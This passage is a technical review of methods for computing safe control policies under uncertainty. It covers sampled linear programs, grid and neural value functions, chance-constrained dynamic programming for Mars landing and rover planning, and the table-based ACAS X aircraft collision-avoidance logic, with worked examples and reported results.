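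### Sampling the constraints

Even with M unknowns, there is still one inequality for every state and action. Kariotoglou and colleagues impose only N of them, chosen at random, where

N ≥ (2/ε) × (M + ln(1/β)).

With enough samples, the solution violates the inequality for at most a fraction ε of state-action pairs, with confidence 1 − β. For 100 basis functions, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this requires 4,184 samples.

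With sampling, the result is no longer certain to be an upper bound. In the example with two states, if the sample misses the first state, the program lowers the shared number to 0.30 and badly understates that state's value. The guarantee limits how often such violations occur, but not their size or location. These errors also affect every earlier step, since each step uses the values from the one after it. Sampling would weaken the lower bound from the mirror-image program in the same way.

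Kariotoglou and colleagues tested the method on a point that moves through a box in five steps, with random noise, towards a small target at the centre. They simulated the resulting policy 100 times from each of 100 starting points and compared its success rate with the predicted probability of success.

| State variables | Inputs | Basis functions | Sampled constraints | Average gap between prediction and simulation | Computing time per step |
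|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 4,184 | 0.07 | 6 s |
| 3 | 3 | 500 | 20,184 | 0.10 | 135 s |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 0.22 | 970 s |

The article describes the largest case as eight-dimensional, but that counts four inputs as well as four state variables. A grid can handle four state variables, although four inputs would make each backward step take a lot of computation.

The gap may arise because the program overstates the best achievable probability, because the policy falls short of it, or both. The policy's simulated success rate is a lower bound on the best achievable probability, apart from sampling error. If the prediction is a valid upper bound, the best achievable probability lies between the two. An average gap of 0.22 leaves that value very uncertain.

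The number of samples matters a great deal. In the case with three state variables, Kariotoglou and colleagues compared their policy with a conventional controller they had tuned for the task. The two success rates differed by 0.28 on average with 400 sampled constraints, fewer than the 500 unknown weights, and by 0.04 with 40,000.

The team also used the method to steer a 1:43 scale race car around a tight corner with an obstacle in it. The model had six state variables and two inputs, and the manoeuvre took about half a second. For a slow entry, the predicted success probability was 0.98 and the car succeeded in 100 of 100 simulated runs. For a fast entry, the prediction was 1.00 and the car succeeded in 99 of 100. The policy passed the obstacle on different sides at low and high speed, because a car that turns sharply at high speed can skid. The team then ran the real car ten times from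 each starting condition, with commands computed in advance, and reported that it drove successfully through the corner. Even if all ten runs from a starting condition succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Schmid and Lygeros compared their basis functions with a grid by simulating a robot crossing a room 50 metres square with interior walls. At each step the robot turns on the spot and then moves three metres, but its direction is slightly wrong. The basis functions generally gave higher probabilities than the grid, including at the edges of the room and between two walls, where the grid showed a reduced chance of success. They were also slower: for 20 time steps, 400 basis functions took 5,355 seconds, while a grid of 10,000 points took 90. This was partly because the grid program computed its transition probabilities once and stored them, while the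 other program drew new samples at every step. Storing them is practical only with few state variables, so the test favoured the grid. Still, Schmid and Lygeros concede that linear programming is no more efficient than dynamic programming, and that the computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### A small grid above a tracking controller

*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the grid but applies it to a much smaller problem. The test vehicle is a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation. It has 100 seconds to reach a target without touching any walls, while random disturbances push it sideways.

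The lower layer of the system uses model predictive control (MPC). Every 0.1 seconds, the controller plans a short sequence of thrust and turning commands that follows a reference path, then applies the first command. It keeps speed and tilt within limits but ignores the walls and the disturbances. Every 2.5 seconds, the upper layer gives it one of 100 possible reference commands. The controller always responds to a given state and reference in the same way, so together with the quadcopter it forms a Markov decision process whose actions are the reference commands. Dynamic programming can then find the best reference command for each state.

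To shrink this process, Schmid and colleagues require the controller to have the quadcopter level and stationary at a fixed height at the end of every 2.5-second interval. At those moments, 10 of the 12 variables always have the same values, so the grid needs only the two horizontal coordinates. This works because the disturbances affect only those two coordinates. The drawback is that the quadcopter has to stop every 2.5 seconds.

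The system still computes a full policy. On the easiest course, the quadcopter waited in a corner for ten steps until the disturbances pushed it into a good position, then tried a narrow gap.

A grid treats every position in a square as if it were the centre, which can overstate safety near a wall. The team takes three precautions against this:

- The controller gives the same commands from anywhere in a square, provided the disturbances are the same.
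- The program shrinks the safe area and the target by the greatest distance that two flights starting in the same square could drift apart.
- After each move, the program uses the lowest value among the neighbouring squares.

With these precautions, Schmid and colleagues prove that the computed probability is a lower bound on the policy's true probability of success. The proof assumes that the vehicle follows a linear model, that the disturbances are independent from one moment to the next, and that the program uses the exact probabilities of moving between squares. A real quadcopter is only approximately linear, and real gusts last longer than a moment, so the disturbances they cause are not independent.

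The team compared the computed bound with 100 simulated flights on each of five courses.

| Course | Computed lower bound | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Letters (ETH and MIT) | 0.720 | 0.59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 0.10 |

On the three hardest courses, the simulation results are consistent with the bound, but the bound is too low to be useful. Always assuming the worst neighbouring square lowers the bound a little at each step, and these reductions add up over as many as 40 steps. A finer grid would tighten the bound but take longer to compute. Simulating the 100 commands had already taken about ten hours on a laptop processor, and the dynamic programming took another 72 minutes for each course.

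On the two easiest courses, the supposed lower bound is higher than the simulated success rate. Schmid and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, because they used only 200 simulations per command to estimate the transition probabilities and only 100 flights to measure success. The small number of flights cannot be the main explanation on the simple course, because if the true success probability were 0.995, the chance of nine or more failures in 100 flights would be a few in a billion.

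The 200 simulations per command are a more likely cause. Suppose each command has a 0.5% chance of a disturbance large enough to cause a collision. There is a 37% chance that none of the 200 simulations would include such a disturbance, yet about 18% of flights with 40 commands would fail because of one. Dynamic programming makes the problem worse because it chooses the command that looks best, which favours commands whose samples happened to include too few large disturbances. These results do not contradict the proof, which requires exact transition probabilities, but without an allowance for sampling error the computed probabilities are estimates rather than bounds.

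### Learning a value function with help from physics

Regular stops may suit a quadcopter, but an aeroplane cannot make them. A neural network can represent the value function without requiring stops. Hoshino and Nakahira train one with RL, correcting it with a differential equation as well as sampled trajectories. The recursion becomes this equation when the time steps are very short, and the training program can check whether the network satisfies it at any point, including points that no trajectory has visited.

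Their first test uses a point that moves along a line with random noise and has to reach position 2 within two units of time. The best policy is to move right at the maximum speed of 1. If v is the probability of success, x the position and τ the time remaining, then

∂v/∂τ = ∂v/∂x + ½ ∂²v/∂x².

The left side is the rate at which the chance of success increases with extra time. On the right, the first term comes from the steady movement towards the target and the second from the noise. The residual is the difference between the two sides when the network's output takes the place of v. Training reduces a weighted sum of three squared errors:

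loss = w₁ × (RL error)² + w₂ × (residual)² + w₃ × (boundary error)².

The RL error is the gap between the current estimate and the target value from a sampled step. The boundary error measures how far the network's values are from the correct ones at the edges of the problem, such as 1 on reaching the target and 0 if time runs out first. At first only the RL error counts, and then the weight gradually shifts to the other two errors.

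This order matters. Hoshino and Nakahira trained each method ten times on a test problem with an exact solution. When they used only the differential equation and the boundary conditions, six of the ten runs produced poor policies, even though their residuals were no larger than those of the successful runs. Any constant satisfies the equation, because its derivatives are zero, and only the boundary conditions rule it out. A function that is nearly constant except for a sharp change beside the boundary can therefore have small residuals at most sampled points. RL alone found a good policy in all ten runs but gave less accurate probabilities. The combined method also found a good policy every time, and its probabilities were about as accurate as those from the successful runs without RL.

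Hoshino and Nakahira prove that the network's error is at most the boundary error plus a constant times the residual. Designers can't calculate this bound in practice because the constant is unknown and the bound depends on the largest errors anywhere, while training measures averages over sampled points. The proof also assumes that noise affects every state variable, which isn't true in their second test, where road friction is a state variable that stays constant throughout each run.

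In the second test, a car must enter a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. The problem has eight variables, including the time remaining, so there is no grid solution for comparison. Hoshino and Nakahira instead simulated the trained policies and compared their success rates with the networks' predictions. The mean squared error was 0.0586 for the combined method, and 0.0636 and 0.0657 for two versions of RL alone. The improvement came mainly in states far from those that the RL policy had visited, while RL alone was more accurate near them. A mean squared error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24, so the true probability might be 0.75 when the network predicts 0.99.

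### A learned lower bound

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* trains a network on a quantity designed to give a lower bound on the probability of success. Its update rule is

V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γ × expected V(s′)}}.

Here s′ is the next state and M is a fixed number. The function h is M in the unsafe set and −M elsewhere, and g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere. The rule therefore sets V to −M in the target and to M in the unsafe set. In other states, V is the expected next value multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, capped at g. If V(s) is negative, the policy's probability of success is at least −V(s)/M.

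The discount guarantees that the rule has a single solution, but it also shrinks the bound at every step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to reach the target in exactly 100 steps gets a bound of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The method corrects for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps in a run. The correction restores the value to 1 in this example, but the result is no longer a certified bound. Even the uncorrected figure is a bound only if V satisfies the update rule exactly, and a trained network satisfies it only approximately.

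One test compared the estimates with exact probabilities in FrozenLake, a small game played on a grid of squares. The correction brought the estimates closer to the true values, although this test used a simpler update rule. For the larger benchmarks, the paper gives costs and success rates but no check of the predicted probabilities. A simulated fixed-wing aircraft reached its target safely in 89% of runs, compared with 74% for an earlier method with the same amount of training. The Hopper robot succeeded in about 94% of runs with 10% noise added to its actions.

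These tests required a success probability of only 0.5. In a separate Hopper experiment, thresholds of 0.8 and above made the cost rise sharply but barely improved the success rate.

### What a prediction of 0.99 supports

Suppose a network predicts a success probability of 0.99 for an aircraft with eight state variables, and there is no grid solution to check it against. The designer can test the prediction by freezing the policy, simulating many independent flights and counting the successes. This test is needed because the prediction alone isn't enough evidence of the aircraft's success rate. Its accuracy depends on the number of flights, not the number of state variables, although each flight takes longer to simulate with a more detailed model.

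If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent flights is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 10,000 flights without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If 100 of 10,000 flights fail, the failure rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty. The quadcopter succeeded in 91 of 100 flights, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 84% to 96%.

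The result applies only to the starting conditions the designer tested. If every flight starts from the same state, the test doesn't measure safety from other states. If the starting states are random, the test measures average safety and can miss a small dangerous region. For example, a policy that always fails from one in 5,000 starting states has a 14% chance of completing 10,000 random flights without a failure. The designer can run extra simulations from states where the network predicts trouble. Those flights need a separate count, because including them would distort the average.

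The designer also has to choose the policy before the final test. A policy with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure. If the designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reporting only that policy's result would make it look safer than it is, so the designer should test it again on new flights.

The limit of 3 in 10,000 holds only within the simulator. An error in its gust model would affect all 10,000 flights, so the designer needs measurements from the real vehicle to check that model.

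## Landing on and driving across Mars under a limit on risk

Mission planners usually accept a slightly riskier landing if it shortens the rover's drive to the places it will study, as long as the risk stays under a limit. A lander that only maximised its probability of a safe touchdown would head for the flattest ground within reach, however far that was from those places. For the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, operators set minimum probabilities of safe landing of 91% and 96%, and used these when deciding whether to correct the spacecraft's course before it entered the Martian atmosphere. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) builds such a limit into dynamic programming. Its method looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that keep the probability of failure within the limit.

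A policy suits a Mars landing because nobody on Earth can steer the spacecraft during the descent. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and the signal delay was 14 minutes. Engineers can compute the policy in advance and store it as a table, so the spacecraft only has to look up each command.

### Putting a price on risk

Consider a mission with three possible routes. The last three columns show the cost plus a charge for risk, at three different prices.

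| Route | Cost | Risk of failure | Total at price 100 | Total at price 1,000 | Total at price 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3% | 13 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 14 | 0.8% | 14.8 | 22 | 38 |
| C | 30 | 0.1% | 30.1 | 31 | 33 |

A planner who maximises safety picks C, which has more than twice the cost of B and a risk 0.7 percentage points lower. A 1% limit on risk rules out A, and B has the lower cost of the two remaining routes.

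A computer can check three routes one by one, but a spacecraft has far too many possible policies for that. Ono and colleagues therefore choose a price λ, known in mathematics as a Lagrange multiplier, and minimise

expected cost + λ × risk.

B has a lower total than A once 0.022λ exceeds the cost difference of 4, which happens when λ is about 182. C has a lower total than B once 0.007λ exceeds 16, at about 2,286. Any λ between these values leads to B. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ doesn't have to be set within this range beforehand, because the program raises it when the resulting policy is too risky and lowers it when the risk is below the limit.

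### Adding up the risk of each step

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any point in the mission:

P(failure at one or more steps) ≤ Δ.

Ordinary dynamic programming adds up costs one step at a time, and this probability is not a sum of that kind. Ono and colleagues replace the constraint with a stricter one, based on Boole's inequality:

P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step N) ≤ Δ.

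The random-tree planner for storms used the same bound. Any policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one. For three independent steps with a risk of 0.3% each, the sum is 0.9% and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.897%. The gap is much wider when one failure lasts for several steps, because the sum counts it again at each step.

Risk now accumulates in the same way as cost, so the backward step needs only one extra term:

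J_k(s) = minimum over actions of [cost of the step + λ × (1 if s is unsafe, 0 if safe) + expected J_(k+1)].

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the cheapest policy with a price of zero. If its summed risk is within the limit, stop.
2. Compute the policy with the lowest possible summed risk. If even that is over the limit, report that there is no solution.
3. Choose a price, compute the best policy for it, and work backwards again to find that policy's summed risk.
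4. Adjust the price and repeat step 3 until the remaining error is small enough.

A standard root-finding routine picks the new risk penalties, and the search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. The program returns a policy within the risk limit and a bound on how much better any other permitted policy could be.

To see how much safety margin the sum adds, Ono and colleagues planned paths of 50 steps around obstacles on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. With limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the summed risks were 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%. They simulated 10,000 runs for each limit, and the vehicle failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of them. The last figure is only six failures, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.13%. That is too few runs to confirm that the risk stays within the 0.1% limit, although the inequality guarantees that it does within the model.

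### Four million landing points

The Mars test covers a 2 km by 2 km square at a site called East Margaritifer. The terrain data come from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. At a resolution of one metre, the map has four million points. Steep slopes and rocks count as unsafe.

The state is the point where the lander would come down if it made no further corrections. The lander can move this point by up to 3,000 m during entry, 20 m during the powered descent, and 6 m in a final manoeuvre to avoid hazards. Each correction has a random error, whose three-sigma values are 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively. The cost is the shortest drive that takes the rover to a required number of the nine scientific targets on the map.

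| Risk limit | Computed risk | First aiming point | Expected drive | Final price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | Near target D | 637.81 m | 725 |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | Near target E | 644.82 m | 801 |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | Near target E | 645.54 m | 911 |

Landing near D means a shorter drive but more obstacles nearby. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% moves the aiming point to E, which adds 7 m to the drive and makes failure about 60 times less likely. Few mission planners would reject that trade, but a program with a 1% limit does, because it has no reason to reduce the risk further. The problem is visible in the program's penalty for failure, 725, which treats losing the mission as equivalent to 725 m of driving. Planners can avoid this mistake by computing the policy for several limits and comparing the results.

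In 40 runs with randomly placed targets and a risk limit of 0.1%, the computation took only 188 seconds on average, in Matlab on an Intel Core 2 processor with 2 GB of memory. The thunderstorm planner took much longer with far fewer states, but it had to plan many more steps. This problem has only two state variables and three decisions.

Ono and colleagues also planned a lunar landing with a 10% risk limit, but used the same Martian terrain. Some slow routes to the Moon let a lander arrive more steeply, which shrinks the area where it might land. Allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 shortened the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m.

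All these results come from simulations, and no spacecraft has flown the policies. The simulations use real terrain, but the model reduces the landing to three random displacements and leaves out parachute and engine failures. A risk of 0.0094% also depends on the extreme tails of the assumed error distributions and on rocks too small to appear in images taken from orbit. Ono and colleagues checked the optimisation, though not the landing model, by comparing a simplified, one-decision version with an exhaustive search of all four million aiming points. In 100 trials, the extra cost always stayed within the computed bound, and in 24 it was zero.

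### Driving as a fourth stage

These tests represent the drive only as a distance. *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, an earlier study by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram of a proposed 2018 Mars rover, treats the drive as a fourth decision stage, in which the rover chooses its targets and a path around hazards. The study still assumes that nothing goes wrong during the drive. Its purpose was to help designers decide whether to use a limited landing mass for steering fuel or for a more capable rover.

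The map covered 5 km by 5 km, the rover had to visit 7 of 12 targets, and the risk limit was 1%. Without powered steering or hazard avoidance, the expected drive was 10,443 m. Hazard avoidance alone reduced it to 9,145 m, and both together to 8,657 m. With powered steering alone, the program found no landing area that met the limit.

That last result depends heavily on how the study treats uncertainty. Kuwata and colleagues had no probability distributions for the errors of the two new technologies, so they assumed the worst error. Powered steering could miss by up to 100 m, so the program treated all ground within 100 m of any rock as unsafe. Hazard avoidance helped because it let the lander sidestep small rocks at the end of its descent. With a probabilistic model of the steering error, the program might have found an acceptable landing area without hazard avoidance.

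### Choosing a route at random

In the example with three routes, raising the limit from 1% to 2% changes nothing if the planner has to pick a single route. Route A is still too risky, and route B's risk is less than half the limit. But a planner that chooses A with probability 0.55 and B otherwise has an average risk of 2% and an average cost of about 11.8, compared with 14 for B alone.

Randomised policies appear because the available choices are separated by jumps. At a price of about 182, A and B have the same total, so every mixture of them is equally good, and the planner can set the probabilities to meet the limit exactly. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016), which also uses Mars landing as a test, proves that the saving from randomisation equals the duality gap. This gap is the cost of the best non-randomised policy minus the lower bound from pricing,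 here 14 minus 11.8.

An operator may still refuse to choose a route at random, because the limit holds only on average, as it did for the storm routes. A space mission flies only once, and the chance that it would fly with A's 3% risk is more than half. If it failed, the operator would have to explain why it had picked the more dangerous route at random.

The Mars landing has a similar jump. No penalty on risk gives a risk close to 0.1%, because the aiming point switches from D to E at a penalty of around 800. Using the 1% policy in one landing out of 12 and the 0.1% policy in the rest would raise the average risk to the limit. This would save only about 0.6 m of driving, so there is little reason to randomise here.

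### Remembering whether failure has occurred

Replacing the joint constraint with a sum also changes which policy is best. Under a true limit on the risk of the whole trajectory, only the first failure counts, so a vehicle that has already failed should minimize the objective without regard to risk. A vehicle in the same position that has not failed should act more carefully. The best action therefore depends on the past, which breaks the Markov property.

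*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) restored the property by adding an entire function to the state, which is very hard to compute with. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds only one binary variable. This variable starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the vehicle first enters the unsafe set. The program applies the penalty for risk once per failed trajectory, rather than at every unsafe step. The extra variable adds little computation because the best actions after a failure don't depend on the size of the penalty, so the program computes them only once.

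Penalizing risk at every step can lead to the wrong choice even when two policies have equal costs. Schmid and colleagues give an example with three steps. One policy has a 10% chance of failing at the first step and remaining unsafe, and another has a 20% chance of failing at the last. The summed risks are 0.3 and 0.2, so whatever the size of the penalty, the method of Ono and colleagues prefers the second policy, which is twice as likely to fail.

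In simulations of a small vehicle, the improvement varied with the required safety. When the required probability of staying safe was 90%, the average cost fell from 7,580 to 7,260. In a different layout with a requirement of 60%, it fell from 5,822 to 4,122. The correction probably matters less for space missions, because they usually have much tighter limits and a lander can't move in and out of danger once it has crashed.

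Schmid and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy can be built from at most two ordinary policies, by choosing one at random before the start. The search for the right penalty on risk gets closer to this optimum with each round. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear-programming version that reaches it in a finite number of computations.

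### When failing is cheaper

The exact solution has a side effect that Schmid and colleagues call "controversial". A drone that has strayed into prohibited airspace gains nothing by leaving if the direct way home runs through it. The policy may even cause a failure it could have avoided, because the limit permits some failures and a failed run can score well on the objective, as when a lander crashes and has no distance left to drive.

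*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target with at least 60% probability. On a course with a narrow gap, failed runs under the standard policy had an average cost of 0.68, and successful ones 16.23. Most of the failed robots stayed near the start and never attempted the delivery, while the others took a long, safe route.

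The remedy is to minimise the cost of successful runs only. Kuwata and colleagues had already done something similar by averaging the driving distance over successful landings. However, ignoring the cost of failures would reward the policy for crashing whenever a run's cost became high. The 2026 method therefore lets the program leave out high-cost successful runs too, but those runs then don't count towards the required 60%. The program has to track each run's cost so far, which adds a state variable.

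With this change, the robot fails only when it takes a risk that could benefit it, such as going through the gap. Successful runs cost 1% to 24% less on the four test courses. Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each failure penalty. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes to find a policy and did worse on three of the four courses, partly because it never learned to use the gap. But this problem has only two position variables plus the running cost, which favours a grid-based method.

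### Later work on rovers and spacecraft

Researchers have since applied risk limits to other parts of planetary missions. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) plans paths for a solar-powered rover that can suffer random faults, and keeps the probability of mission failure below a set limit. The related *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) prioritizes safety in driving such a rover back out of the shadow. It uses a version of dynamic programming that allows cautiously for grid errors. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) addresses long rover routes on which the costs of the sections are uncertain and correlated.

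*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a rule for correcting a spacecraft's course to Mars, with a chance constraint on arriving close enough for capture. In 95% of the simulated flights, the spacecraft arrived within about 220,000 km of its aiming point, and the worst miss was about 397,000 km. Both distances are less than the 577,000 km radius the study uses for Mars's sphere of influence.

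*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) combines a random-tree search with an optimiser that refines the path, and includes experiments on physical robots. Starting from a path that ignored risk, the optimiser reduced the probability of a collision by about 69%. When the tree search took risk into account, its initial path had about 97% less risk at a similar control cost. These are relative reductions, so whether a robot meets a mission's limit depends on the starting risk. If that were 20%, a 97% reduction would leave 0.6%, which would meet a limit of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

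## ACAS X: collision avoidance from a computed table

Dynamic programming has advanced further in collision avoidance than in storm routing or planetary landing. It produced the logic of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which has its own aviation standard and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The system is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed to keep aircraft apart. Its computer looks up each instruction in a table that engineers calculated on the ground. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, did much of the work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

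### The rules that ACAS X replaces

Large airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and issues similar instructions, called advisories. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS decides when to alert. TCAS estimates the time until the two aircraft would meet by dividing the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, by the closing speed. Two airliners 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots would meet in 22.5 seconds. If this time is below a threshold and the aircraft may also be too close in altitude, TCAS issues an advisory.

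This calculation assumes that both aircraft keep moving as they are, so engineers added many rules for intruders that accelerate and pilots who don't respond. The rules took decades to write, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the justification for some of them has been lost. Changing one rule can also interfere with others. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that Version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years, although it made only a few changes. It also reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. About half come from aircraft that pass each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 ft.

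For ACAS X, engineers build a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and assign a penalty to each unwanted event. A computer then calculates the best advisory for each situation, so engineers no longer write the rules themselves.

### How the table is made

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe a version with five state variables.

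| State variable | Range | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the pilot's own aircraft | ±4,000 ft | 31 |
| Vertical speed of own aircraft | ±10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Vertical speed of the intruder | ±10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Time until the aircraft are close horizontally, τ | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | – | 19 |

Together these give about 15 million states. The system chooses among 11 actions, including no advisory, "do not climb", climbs at 1,500 and 2,500 ft/min, and matching instructions for descent.

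A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically (about 150 m and 30 m), has a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.0025 for a new alert, 0.008 for a reversal between climb and descend, and 0.009 for strengthening an advisory. A tiny reward for each second without an advisory favors ending the alert once the danger has passed.

The computer then works backwards, one second at a time:

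J_k(s) = minimum over advisories of [cost of the advisory in state s + expected J_(k−1) of the next state].

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected total cost over the remaining k seconds. The step resembles the reach-avoid recursion, but it minimises a sum of costs instead of maximising a probability. The sum includes the cost of any later alerts and reversals as well as that of a near collision, so a value of 0.04 doesn't mean a 4% chance of a near collision.

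The table stores the expected cost of every permitted advisory at each point in a grid of states. Storing only the best advisory would take less space, but an aircraft's state almost always falls between grid points. The onboard computer can estimate the costs there by interpolation, which wouldn't work with advisories such as "climb" and "descend".

### How many alerts is a near collision worth?

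With these penalties, one near collision counts as much as 400 new alerts or 125 reversals. The optimisation therefore sometimes allows a slightly higher risk of collision to avoid a needless alert.

Suppose that alerting now would leave a 0.0005 chance of a near collision. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 0.80 chance that the intruder levels off and no alert is needed. Otherwise the system alerts late, and the chance of a near collision is 0.004. Waiting has an overall risk of 0.20 × 0.004 = 0.0008, so a system that minimised only this risk would alert now. ACAS X also adds a penalty for each alert, which is 0.0025 here. The total for alerting now is then 0.0005 + 0.0025 = 0.0030, and the total for waiting is 0.20 × (0.004 + 0.0025) = 0.0013, so ACAS X would wait. In this example, waiting has the lower total whenever the alert penalty is more than 0.000375.

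Designers can find a suitable alert cost by trying many values and plotting the results. In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied this cost from zero to one and simulated 10,000 encounters at each value. Their logic could match or exceed the safety of TCAS with far fewer alerts.

Holland and colleagues adjusted the costs over nine rounds in fifteen months, comparing each new table with TCAS. The first table produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten within 21 seconds in one encounter. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite. By the last round, ACAS X produced about a third as many reversals as TCAS. Unlike the Mars landing program, this process had no stated limit on risk, so the developers had to check the resulting risk by simulation.

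### Splitting the problem in two

The time τ until two aircraft are close horizontally isn't known exactly. Predicting it requires three more variables: the horizontal distance, the relative speed and the direction of the relative motion. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used a grid with 213,000 vertical states and 730,000 horizontal ones. These combine into about 155 billion states, and a table of costs for all of them would take up over a terabyte.

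They avoided this by treating the encounter as a partially controlled Markov decision process, one in which the actions affect only some of the state variables. The advisories in their system concern only climbing and descending. If they have no effect on horizontal movement, the computer can solve two smaller problems separately:

1. **The vertical problem.** For each value of τ, it calculates the expected cost of every advisory as if the aircraft were certain to be close horizontally in exactly τ seconds.
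2. **The horizontal problem.** For each horizontal state, it calculates the probability D_k that the aircraft will be close in exactly k seconds. This is also a backward recursion, but without any decisions.

In flight, the computer combines the two results:

expected cost of an advisory = sum over k of D_k × J_k(vertical state, advisory),

with one more term for the possibility that the aircraft don't come close within the 39-second horizon. The two tables take about 500 MB, and calculating each took less than two minutes on one processor core. The size of the grid now depends on the sum of the vertical and horizontal states rather than their product, apart from one copy of each table for every value of τ.

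The result is only approximately optimal, since each J_k is computed as if the timing were known for the rest of the encounter. The split also works only if advisories leave horizontal movement unchanged, which is not the case when a pilot turns while climbing. It therefore cannot work for a system that tells aircraft to turn. Unmanned aircraft may need such a system because some of them climb poorly. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, has separate vertical and horizontal logic.

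### Choosing an advisory in flight

The onboard system repeats its calculation every second. TCAS uses a single best estimate of where the intruder is, but ACAS X uses a set of possible states, each weighted by how likely it is. It looks up the costs for each state and takes their weighted average.

Suppose an aircraft is already climbing, and its sensors give a 0.70 chance that the intruder is slightly above and a 0.30 chance that it is slightly below.

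| | Cost of climbing | Cost of descending |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder above (weight 0.70) | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Intruder below (weight 0.30) | 0.003 | 0.080 |
| Weighted average | 0.0149 | 0.0261 |

A system that used only the intruder's most likely position would advise a descent, but the weighted average favours a climb because descending would be very dangerous if the intruder were below.

The computer then adds costs that the table leaves out. For example, the table has no variable for height above the ground, so the computer adds an infinite cost to every advisory below about 1,000 ft. Other costs penalise changing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it. Engineers can add these costs without recalculating the table, but the costs are hand-written rules of the kind that ACAS X was meant to replace. The table was also optimised without them, so the combined system is not guaranteed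 to be optimal.

Encounters with several intruders need another shortcut, since each additional intruder would add at least three variables. ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them. Asmar and Kochenderfer use an invented example to compare two ways of combining the costs.

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
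| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs leads to a climb, while using the maximum leads to a descent. Adding them can make the system alert too late, because the sum counts the cost of an alert once per intruder although the pilot hears only one alert. Using the maximum avoids this.

### When both aircraft have the system

The table is computed as if the intruder had no collision avoidance system. If two equipped aircraft used it independently, both could receive instructions to climb, which would leave them on a collision course. ACAS X therefore keeps TCAS's coordination method. When one aircraft's system selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message not to climb. If both systems select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority, and the other must reverse.

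Asmar and Kochenderfer measured the effect of coordination with 500,000 simulated encounters, each run twice so that each aircraft had priority once. They report the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X table without coordination | 4.92% |
| With priority rule | 1.07% |
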